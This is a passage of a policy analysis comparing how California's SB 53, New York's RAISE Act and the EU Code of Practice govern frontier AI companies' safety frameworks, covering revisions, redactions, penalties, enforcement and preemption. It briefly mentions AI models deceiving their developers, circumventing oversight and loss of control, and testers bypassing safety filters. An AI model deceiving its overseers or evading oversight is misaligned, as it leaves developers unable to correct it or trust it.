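The adherence part of the Code's assessment must list every time the company broke its framework, with the reasons. If a breach might happen again, the company must plan how to prevent it. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar for its own safety policy in October 2024. Anthropic (2026), a page on the policy's history, lists several lapses in the first year, such as a round of evaluations that was three days late and tests that lacked some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.

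Anthropic also changed some of the rules it had broken. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also dropped the requirement for a fixed safety buffer, which its tests in one area had not been designed to establish. These changes may have been sensible, but a company can also improve its compliance record by weakening its commitments. The Code makes such weakening easier to spot, because the AI Office should be able to see the lapse, the reason for it and the new rule.

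The American 30-day rule leaves a gap in which a company can apply a revised framework before publishing it. If a company loosens its framework on 1 March 2027, it has until 31 March to publish the new version. If it releases a model on 10 March that the old version would have blocked, its website could still show the old rules for the next three weeks.

The state could argue that the company had to comply with the published version until replacing it, since the statutes require developers to follow the document they publish. The company would also struggle to write an honest transparency report without revealing the change, because the report, due by 10 March, must summarize the steps taken to follow the framework. A simpler rule would require companies to publish any weakening of a framework before it takes effect.

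The word "material" could also cause disputes. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. By version 3.4, in July, it promised unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and minimally redacted ones to the rest. If the promise had been part of a statutory framework, a company could have called the change minor, and an employee outside the 200 might have disagreed. The Code avoids this dispute by requiring a changelog entry whether or not a change is material.

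### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

The best-known revision so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the March 2025 version's public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time.

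Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. It has turned most of its more demanding safety measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main argument was that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Williams and Freund describe another justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive safeguard or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it.

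Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later took a more favourable view because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, which also cover some internal models. They also pointed out that the old commitment was weaker than many readers believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones.

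None of the three regimes applied straightforwardly to this policy. New York's law was not yet in force, and Anthropic had published a separate document for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). We can still ask what would have happened if the policy had been Anthropic's only framework and all three texts had been in force.

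Under California's SB 53, Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and a justification by 26 March 2026. It published both in February, so it would have met the deadline. The law would have bound Anthropic to the old commitment until the rewrite, but would not have stopped it from dropping the commitment. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would keep companies from abandoning such practices "quietly". That is accurate, but companies can still abandon them if they publish the change and a justification.

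In New York, the deadline and the duty to justify the change would have been the same, but the new text might not have been specific enough to count as "in detail". The New York State Senate's text requires a detailed description of how a developer assesses its thresholds. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it could not yet give very specific advance detail on which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. This is an honest account of the science, but the state could still have asked for more detail.

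Under the EU Code of Practice, Anthropic would have had to give the AI Office the new version by 3 March, assuming it confirmed the document on the day the policy took effect. It would also have needed a changelog explaining how and why the policy had changed. The policy's changelog covers the rewrite in two sentences and a link, while the entry for version 2.0 runs to more than a page. The AI Office would probably have accepted the linked explanation, but it could have asked for a proper list of changes.

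The Code would not have stopped Anthropic from deleting the commitment either, but the deletion would have mattered less because Measure 4.2 would still have barred Anthropic from proceeding with a model whose risks it had judged unacceptable. Anthropic might have argued that a risk is acceptable when competitors already impose it, but the AI Office accepts that marginal-risk argument only in exceptional circumstances.

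Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. The Code requires every signatory to assess both kinds of risk. The American laws' definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with nuclear weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks, so a framework that ignored them would probably have been incomplete under the Code and both American laws. Anthropic avoided this problem by covering both in its separate compliance document.

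There is a reasonable case for letting companies withdraw commitments. If a law made every promise permanent, lawyers would advise companies to promise almost nothing, and a framework written in 2026 could force a company to keep using poor methods in 2028. But Williams and Freund worry that other developers will cite Anthropic's example and weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first, many modelled on it. If enough of them weakened their frameworks, the industry's consensus would change, and an American developer could accurately describe the weaker approach as best practice under item 1.

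Anthropic has since softened the wording. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By version 3.4, the company stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations its specific commitments did not cover. Even in a binding framework, that promise would be very hard to break, because a company could comply by seriously considering a pause and then deciding against it.

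## Publication, redaction and enforcement

People outside a company can't tell whether it is breaking its framework unless they know what the framework contains. California and New York require companies to publish their frameworks but allow redactions. The EU Code requires companies to give the AI Office the full document, but the public may get only a summary or nothing.

### Redactions in California and New York

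California and New York both let a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The California text on Public.Law requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction" and to keep the unredacted version for five years, and New York's rule is the same.

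If a framework explains how staff get access to model weights, the company could black out the name of the device that stores its encryption keys and note that an attacker could use this information. It could not lawfully black out a weak threshold for biological weapons just to avoid criticism, because embarrassment is not a permitted reason for redaction. But it might claim that the threshold would reveal a secret test, and readers could not check this.

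State officials initially have much the same access to a framework as other readers, because neither statute expressly requires a developer to file the unredacted version. New York's DFS office may consider asking for it. The five-year retention rule is presumably meant to let an Attorney General demand the original during an investigation.

Obtaining an unredacted framework from a company could take time. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had answered subpoenas about its security incidents with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the office. The dispute is about incidents, but a company could resist a demand for its unredacted framework in the same way.

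The right to redact may also help the statutes withstand legal challenges. In December 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013, a separate California law on disclosing training data. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the company argued that the law destroyed trade secrets and compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. The trade-secret argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets, but a developer could still object to compelled speech.

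### The AI Office's copy and the public's summary

A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The Code lets signatories redact Model Reports where national security laws require it, but makes no such exception for frameworks. The AI Office must treat the framework as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act.

Measure 10.2, in the text from Samwald and colleagues, requires a signatory to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure does not explain when publication is necessary. It might be necessary for a model that many other companies build on, because those companies need to know which dangers its safeguards don't cover. A signatory does not have to publish a summary of its framework if all its models count as similarly safe to a reference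 model, or safer.

| | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The framework, with redactions | A summary, if necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk |
| What the regulator receives | No separate copy, unless it demands one in an investigation | The full framework |
| What the company may leave out of the public version | Material it must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law | Detail that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
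| Whether it must explain what it left out | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No |

The American approach seems better at exposing weak thresholds and tests. A biologist who reads that a company relies on one multiple-choice quiz can point out that it misses practical skills, and a rival or journalist can repeat the criticism. If a European summary left out the quiz, only the AI Office could object, and it might not have a biologist available.

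The European approach seems better for security. A company has good reasons to hide how it protects its model weights, so the public version may contain little that an expert could criticize. The AI Office can read those details and ask, for example, why 300 people can copy the weights.

A company that sells its models in both California and the EU has to publish a framework for California anyway, and Europeans can read it too. But American officials cannot read the AI Office's unredacted copy.

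### What makes the contents binding

In both states, a developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. Separately, no frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework.

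The rule appears to cover blog posts and interviews, because it is not limited to the documents that the statutes require. For example, a company that followed its framework perfectly could still break the rule if its chief executive told a reporter that its filter stops every request for help with biological weapons, when its own testers had got past the filter in 12 of 100 attempts.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that the filter was perfect but never asked to see the test results would probably not meet the reasonableness requirement. A company that accurately reported its results in March would still be protected if someone found a new way to bypass the filter in June.

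This exception applies only to statements. A developer that breaks its framework through an honest mistake has still violated it, although the court should consider the severity of the violation when setting the penalty.

In the EU, the binding duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act. Signatories to the Code promise to implement their frameworks, but the Commission cannot fine a company simply for breaking that promise. It would have to find that the company had failed to assess or mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires. That would be easy to show if the company had skipped all its biological tests. But a company that gave outside testers 18 days instead of the promised 20 might have broken its framework without breaching the Act.

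Conversely, a company could follow a poor framework exactly and still breach Article 55 because the framework did not control the risk.

### The size of the penalties

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who seeks or imposes it | The Attorney General, through a court | The Attorney General, through a court | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
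| Main grounds | Breaking the framework, misleading statements, missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents | The same | Breaching the Act's duties, giving the Commission misleading information, or refusing its orders or access to a model |

The penalty clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would violate either statute, but the state would have to seek a penalty under another law, such as a consumer protection law. New York's DFS office can separately charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement.

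Neither state's law explains how to count violations. Suppose a company promises outside testers three weeks with every new model and gives them one week with each of four models. If each model counts as a violation, the maximum is $4 million in California. In New York, it is

$1 million + 3 × $3 million = $10 million.

The company might argue that it committed only one violation because it made a single decision to shorten all the tests. In New York, it might also argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows an earlier judgment, which would reduce the maximum to $4 million there too.

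The European maximum is much higher. For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Even a $1 million penalty in California would hardly affect the finances of a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, which takes in that much about every 26 minutes. Publicity and the cost of a lawsuit probably worry such a company more.

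### Whether binding promises become vague

The duty to comply gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. The first public dispute over SB 53 compliance shows how unclear wording can help a developer.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, one level below "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving its developer or otherwise acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by not following its own framework.

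OpenAI disputed this, saying that it required those safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone on long tasks), and that its evaluations had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's staff may well have intended the reading the company gives, but a framework that supports two readings is much harder to enforce, and the ambiguity benefits the company that wrote it. California courts could discourage such ambiguity by interpreting unclear promises against the developer, as courts often do with the drafter of an unclear contract, but SB 53 does not require them to.

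A company can also leave its demanding promises out of the statutory document, as OpenAI did with its pledge to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability.

Supporters of binding frameworks can reasonably reply to some of this that a company can change a specific promise by publishing the new version and a justification. It can also write exceptions into the promise. For example, "Testers get three weeks, unless the chief executive approves less time and we publish the reason" is specific, enforceable and easy to comply with. The small penalties also give companies less reason to weaken their frameworks than large ones would.

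A company can still be liable for a promise it moves to a voluntary document. If it publicly claims to withhold dangerous models until certain safeguards are ready, and it does not, the claim may be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state would have to prove more than a broken promise, though. A company that meant to keep its promise but later changed its mind may not have misled anyone when it made the promise.

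Companies seem to have the strongest incentive to write vaguely in California, where no official can ask them to justify their wording the way the AI Office can in the EU.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This promise is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can see whether the assessments are on the website. The state would still have to show that the commitment was part of OpenAI's statutory framework, or that OpenAI had left a required summary out of a transparency report.

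A private watchdog group based both complaints on what OpenAI had published. California's legislators hoped disclosure would work this way, but such a group cannot seek the statutory penalty or compel a company to produce documents.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September, as part of a wider investigation that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. His *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that his department was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. OpenAI responded that it looked forward to explaining the incident and the steps it had taken since, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

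In his complaint of 16 November, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. Both accusations resemble violations of SB 53, but the complaint's caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Under SB 53, Bonta would have to connect a misleading statement to catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, or to OpenAI's published framework. Connecting it to an internal policy that OpenAI had left out of that framework would not be enough. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The unfair competition law is much broader. IBTimes UK describes it as covering "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business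 practices in general.

The remedies are broader too. SB 53's enforcement clause provides for a civil penalty, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The complaint asks for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the state would need to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the $1 million maximum that SB 53 sets for a single violation. It might reach that number if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

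The case could therefore change how OpenAI tests its models without settling what SB 53 requires. A ruling on OpenAI's public statements might still influence what other developers are willing to write in their frameworks.

The European Commission made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. The requests do not mean that it has found a breach, but it can fine a company for ignoring one or giving misleading answers, on that ground alone. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond, so a first penalty would probably take months.

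The public may also see little of a European inquiry. Outsiders cannot compare a company's conduct with a framework they have never read in full, so the Commission will have to find most breaches itself or hear about them from insiders.

### Federal preemption

A federal law could preempt, or override, the state statutes. Congress had not passed one by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

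Federal opponents of state AI regulation have tried to block it in several ways. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, in Executive Order 14365, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

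None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He seems right that an executive order alone cannot eliminate them, but the task force could still persuade a court that a particular state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

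Lawsuits and political pressure can weaken or stop state AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had decided the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against it. In Utah, a bill similar to SB 53 died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). California and New York have so far kept their laws, but federal opposition could discourage other states from copying them.

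The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. Like the state laws, it applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those three areas cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law. The word "new" might leave existing laws in force but block later additions, such as a New York rule requiring developers to file their frameworks.

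On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different approach, floor preemption, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A federal floor would be hard to apply to a state law that was stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose a federal law required annual audits and gave developers five days to report an incident. New York's law would be stricter on reporting, with its 72-hour deadline, but weaker on audits, which it doesn't require. New York could keep its deadline if courts compared the laws provision by provision, but if they compared whole statutes, someone would have to decide whether faster reporting was more protective than an annual audit.

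Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, told the panel Keith covered that companies need a consistent national standard and that conflicting rules are especially costly for small businesses. That argument is reasonable for AI laws in general but weaker here, because only companies with revenue above $500 million need a framework and the two states' lists are almost identical. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposed a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks these frameworks address.

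*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A federal law that removes state protections without replacing them is therefore unlikely. But a federal floor isn't guaranteed, because Trump could veto it and Democrats would need Republican votes for the two-thirds majorities required to override him.

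## What published frameworks contain and whether one can satisfy all three regimes

Until Congress passes a single rule, a company that sells a frontier model in California, New York and the EU may have to satisfy three texts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Twenty companies had promised one at the Seoul summit or later, so at least eight had not published one. Companies have since adapted these policies to the law in different ways.

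### One document or two

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and describes it as its framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". In February 2026, Anthropic said it uses this framework and other public documents to address requirements that include the RAISE Act and the EU Code. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

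OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The framework mentions SB 53 and the EU Code, but not the RAISE Act, and describes OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of the company's approach.

The separation matters because California can directly enforce only the promises in the statutory document. Anthropic's explanation, that a voluntary policy can go further than the law, is reasonable. But the arrangement also lets a company keep its most demanding promises in the voluntary policy, where they are hardest to enforce.

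It can also be unclear which commitments belong to the legal document and which to the voluntary one. OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of its voluntary Preparedness Framework for more detail on governance. Under that framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If the reference makes the appendix part of the statutory framework, California could object when executives release a model without consulting the group. If it doesn't, OpenAI's answer to item 9, on internal governance, is only a few general sentences.

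A company that uses one document for several regimes also risks letting one regulator enforce promises it made for another. In its legal document, OpenAI "commits to ensuring that this FGF is state-of-the-art". The EU Code requires this, but California does not. Because the document is also OpenAI's Californian framework, California's Attorney General could argue that the promise binds the company there too. OpenAI could answer that it made the promise only for the Code, and a court might be reluctant to decide what the state of the art is.

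OpenAI limits some other promises by region. Its promise to plan how to correct breaches of its framework applies only under the Code. It also gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes", while a different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with SB 53.

Google DeepMind and Meta do not divide their documents this way. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, the only reference to any of the three regimes is a footnote link to Anthropic's page on SB 53. But some of its wording resembles the Code's, such as the statement that responsibilities are "allocated across all levels of the organization". Google has signed the Code, so the AI Office should have its full framework, which may contain more than the public version.

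Meta announced version 2 of its framework on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), without naming a law. However, Meta promises in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* to send authorities summaries of internal-use risk "as appropriate" and to explain redactions. Both promises resemble duties in the American statutes.

SB 53 does not expressly require a company to label its framework as the statutory one. Without a label, outsiders cannot be sure which promises bind the company, and Google or Meta may have another document that serves as its statutory framework. Requiring every developer to identify its statutory framework would remove the doubt.

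### Four documents compared

The table compares the four documents on thresholds, outside assessment, internal use, responsible officers and standards. Anthropic's column covers version 3.1 of its voluntary policy, so the provisions listed there help with legal compliance only if the Frontier Compliance Framework repeats them.

| | Anthropic, 2 April 2026 (voluntary) | OpenAI, 28 May 2026 (legal) | Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | Meta, 8 April 2026 |
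|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds? | Mostly descriptions in words | Tiers described in words; test scores not published | Levels described in words; test scores not published | Based on how far a model would contribute to a threat scenario |
| Commitment to outside assessment? | Yes, external review of certain risk reports | No: the company "may" seek it | Only "where required or appropriate" | Only "where appropriate" |
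| Internal use? | Yes, for some internal models | "In some cases" | Yes, for high-risk uses | Yes, through regular assessments |
| Responsible officers? | Responsible Scaling Officer | Companies and boards, but no single officer for the whole process | None identified | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Standards? | RAND's security levels, in its advice to the industry | ISO 42001, NIST's AI framework and ISO security standards | RAND's security levels | A "Lines of Defense" model of risk management |

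None of the four gives the public a full set of numerical thresholds, so readers can learn what each company is worried about but not which test result would make it act. OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds "measurable" and has set levels of test performance that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but it does not publish those levels. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" in a way that adds expected harm "at severe scale". The company also sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones to warn that a model may soon reach them.

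California probably accepts this. New York requires a detailed description of how a company handles its thresholds, so it could reasonably ask for the missing numbers. A company might want to keep its test questions secret, but publishing the passing score would reveal little to an attacker.

OpenAI and Google promise the public less outside assessment than they accepted by signing the Code, which normally requires independent evaluators. OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That would satisfy California but seems too vague for New York, because it doesn't indicate when OpenAI would seek that input. Anthropic's voluntary policy has separate sections on choosing external reviewers, their timing and access, and what a review contains.

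OpenAI's wording on internal use may be too narrow even for California. OpenAI applies its process to internal models "in some cases", and only to risks that result from circumventing oversight. Item 10 covers catastrophic risk from internal use generally and gives circumvention as an example. If an employee used an internal model with its refusals switched off to plan a biological attack, the model would be following instructions, so OpenAI's process might not cover the risk even though item 10 does.

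Google DeepMind addresses the case of that employee directly. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to control misuse by insiders for now. It reserves extra safeguards for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure, once a model has reached a relevant capability level. This answers item 10, although one can disagree with the judgment.

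Google DeepMind is much vaguer about who makes decisions. Its governance section is three sentences long, and elsewhere the framework assigns the decision on a model's remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new capability levels and stronger security but called the governance section "thin". If Google relies on this document in New York, it will probably need to rewrite the section before January 2027. Meta, by contrast, identifies the two officers who can approve a model or demand more tests. It also promises the Director of Alignment and Risk enough staff, money and computing power to do the job.

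Google's approach could cause a different problem in the EU because Google DeepMind may consider the safeguards on other companies' models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If a similar model has few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". For example, if testers got past Google's biological filter in 12 of 100 attempts and past a rival's in 40, the rival's weaker filter would count in favour of releasing Google's model. Three months after Google published this version of its framework, the AI Office told signatories that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, so Google may need a narrower rule for the EU.

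Information on other companies' documents is more limited. METR's count includes Microsoft and Amazon. Future of Life Institute (2025) examined the version of xAI's Risk Management Framework dated 20 August 2025, more than a month before Newsom signed SB 53.

### Scoring studies

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, published the most recent broad assessment of these frameworks, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each expert graded the subjects they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

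The grade for safety frameworks draws on four indicators developed by SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible. The table compares the July 2026 grades with those in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
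| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, although one wrote that its retreat from a unilateral pause had undermined frameworks "across the board". They praised Meta's account of how attacks might happen but criticized its treatment of chemical and biological risks and its undisclosed thresholds. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and they found no defined decision-maker or oversight body in xAI's framework. If xAI relied on such a document in California, it would struggle to show that it had addressed item 9.

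Small changes in these grades should not carry much weight. The panel gained a member between the two editions, and reviewers could decide for themselves how much each indicator mattered. They also relied mainly on what companies chose to disclose, and the institute could not verify most company claims.

The grades also do not measure legal compliance. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers the relevant provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's law and the Code as background, but told them not to use these as a marking scheme. The published comments on Anthropic and OpenAI mainly concern their voluntary policies. OpenAI had released its legal document only six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

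A low grade does not necessarily mean that a company has broken the law. Mistral received an F because it had published no framework, but the Code does not always require publication, so Mistral could have given a full framework only to the AI Office. xAI's D would also be compatible with meeting most of California's requirements, because a weak approach can still satisfy them.

Other studies have also compared companies' frameworks. METR looks for elements that the policies share, and in the 2024 first edition of its study it found capability thresholds in every policy it examined. In its 2025 ratings, SaferAI scored Anthropic highest, at 35%, and rated no company's risk management better than "weak". In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute set several of the Code's measures beside the text of five companies' frameworks. The comparison helps show where the language overlaps, but Anthropic,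 Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the versions it used.

None of these studies tests a company's current statutory framework against all ten American items and the final Code. Without such a study, the best way to see whether a single framework could satisfy all three regimes is to try drafting it.

### Extending a Californian framework

Suppose a company's framework meets SB 53 by covering all ten items honestly but briefly, and the company also wants to use it in New York and the EU. This should be possible in principle. CSIS found that state and international regimes largely agree on the basic tasks of assessing risks, reducing them and disclosing how. The table shows what the company would have to add.

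| Item in the SB 53 framework | What New York adds | What the EU Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | Which standards the company uses, and for what | Measures that are at least state-of-the-art where appropriate |
| 2. Thresholds | How the company sets each threshold and tests for it | Measurable tiers for each systemic risk where suitable, always including manipulation; one tier not yet reached; reasons, a safety margin and forecasts |
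| 3. Mitigations | Which safeguards apply at each threshold | Safeguards planned for each tier and robust against attack |
| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Who conducts the review, what evidence they use, and what counts as extensive | Rules for accepting risk, and a duty not to proceed if it is unacceptable |
| 5. Outside assessment | When outsiders take part, or why they don't | Independent evaluators for each systemic risk, with exceptions, and access for researchers after release |
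| 6. Updates | What triggers an update and how the company judges that a model has changed substantially | A yearly check of adequacy and adherence, trigger points for lighter tests, and a changelog |
| 7. Weight security | The main controls and how they work | A Security Goal and measures that achieve it |
| 8. Incidents | Who investigates, and how the company responds | A search of outside sources, plus EU reporting categories and deadlines |
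| 9. Governance | Who can block a release and who settles disputes | Four defined responsibilities, adequate resources and a healthy risk culture |
| 10. Internal use | Which uses the company assesses, and how it controls them | An account of internal use in the Model Report, at least for models on the EU market |

The New York column is an interpretation of "in detail", and the DFS office may eventually ask for more or less. The EU column also includes matters that a signatory may explain mainly in its Model Report or carry out in practice, and the framework can describe many of them at a high level.

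The Code also requires some content that is not on California's list. The company must disclose whether governments or other outside actors influence its decisions, and it must look for systemic risks well beyond catastrophic ones.

Item 5 shows how the text might change. For California, the company could write:

"We ask outside specialists to test a model when their expertise would help."

For New York, it might expand this to:

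"Our safety team asks outside biologists to test a model that scores within ten points of our biological threshold. They have two weeks, and the chief risk officer receives their report before deciding on release."

The EU version would have to go further:

"Independent evaluators test every model we place on the EU market for each systemic risk, unless an exception in the Code applies. They normally have at least 20 business days and can use the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate."

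If the company published only the EU version, it could use that version in all three places, but it would also give California's Attorney General a specific promise to enforce. The words "we place on the EU market" limit that promise to the EU, so a company would probably include them if it wanted to keep its freedom elsewhere and leave them out if it wanted a single worldwide practice.

Combining the strictest rules can create similar problems. Suppose the company simplifies its incident procedure by promising to report every critical safety incident to every authority within 48 hours. If it discovers an incident on Monday morning and tells California on Friday, it is well within California's normal 15-day deadline but has broken its own framework. Promising to report "within the deadline that applies in each place" would sound less impressive but be much safer. OpenAI takes this approach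 in its legal document, promising to report "within the required deadlines".

### Adapting an EU framework for the American states

The opposite exercise looks easier, because the Code asks for more. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for example, draws primarily on the Code, and a company could use its headings as the basis for a European document. However, even a framework that fully complied with the Code might fall short in California or New York for several reasons:

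- **Publication.** The company may have published only a summary, or nothing, while both states require the framework itself, with limited redactions.
- **Standards.** Measure 1.1 does not require a section on standards. The company would have to add one to cover item 1, even if it explained that it found few of them useful.
- **Small catastrophes.** The company would need to check that its tiers are low enough to catch the smaller disasters in the American definition.
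- **Models outside the EU.** A framework written for models on the EU market might omit a model that the company offers only in America or uses only internally. The American framework must cover all of the company's frontier models.
- **Weight security.** Item 7 has no equivalent of the Code's exception for less capable models, so the company must describe how it protects the unreleased weights of any frontier model.
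- **Incident definitions.** The company must be able to identify critical safety incidents as the states define them. These include some cases in which a model deceives its developer without injuring anyone, which may not match any of the Code's reporting categories.
- **Modified models.** Item 6 includes the criteria for deciding that a change is large enough to require a new transparency report. The Code has its own rules for updating a Model Report, and the two tests may give different answers.

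New York might also find the Code's high-level descriptions too general. The Model Report may contain the missing information, but a confidential report to the AI Office does not satisfy New York's duty to publish.

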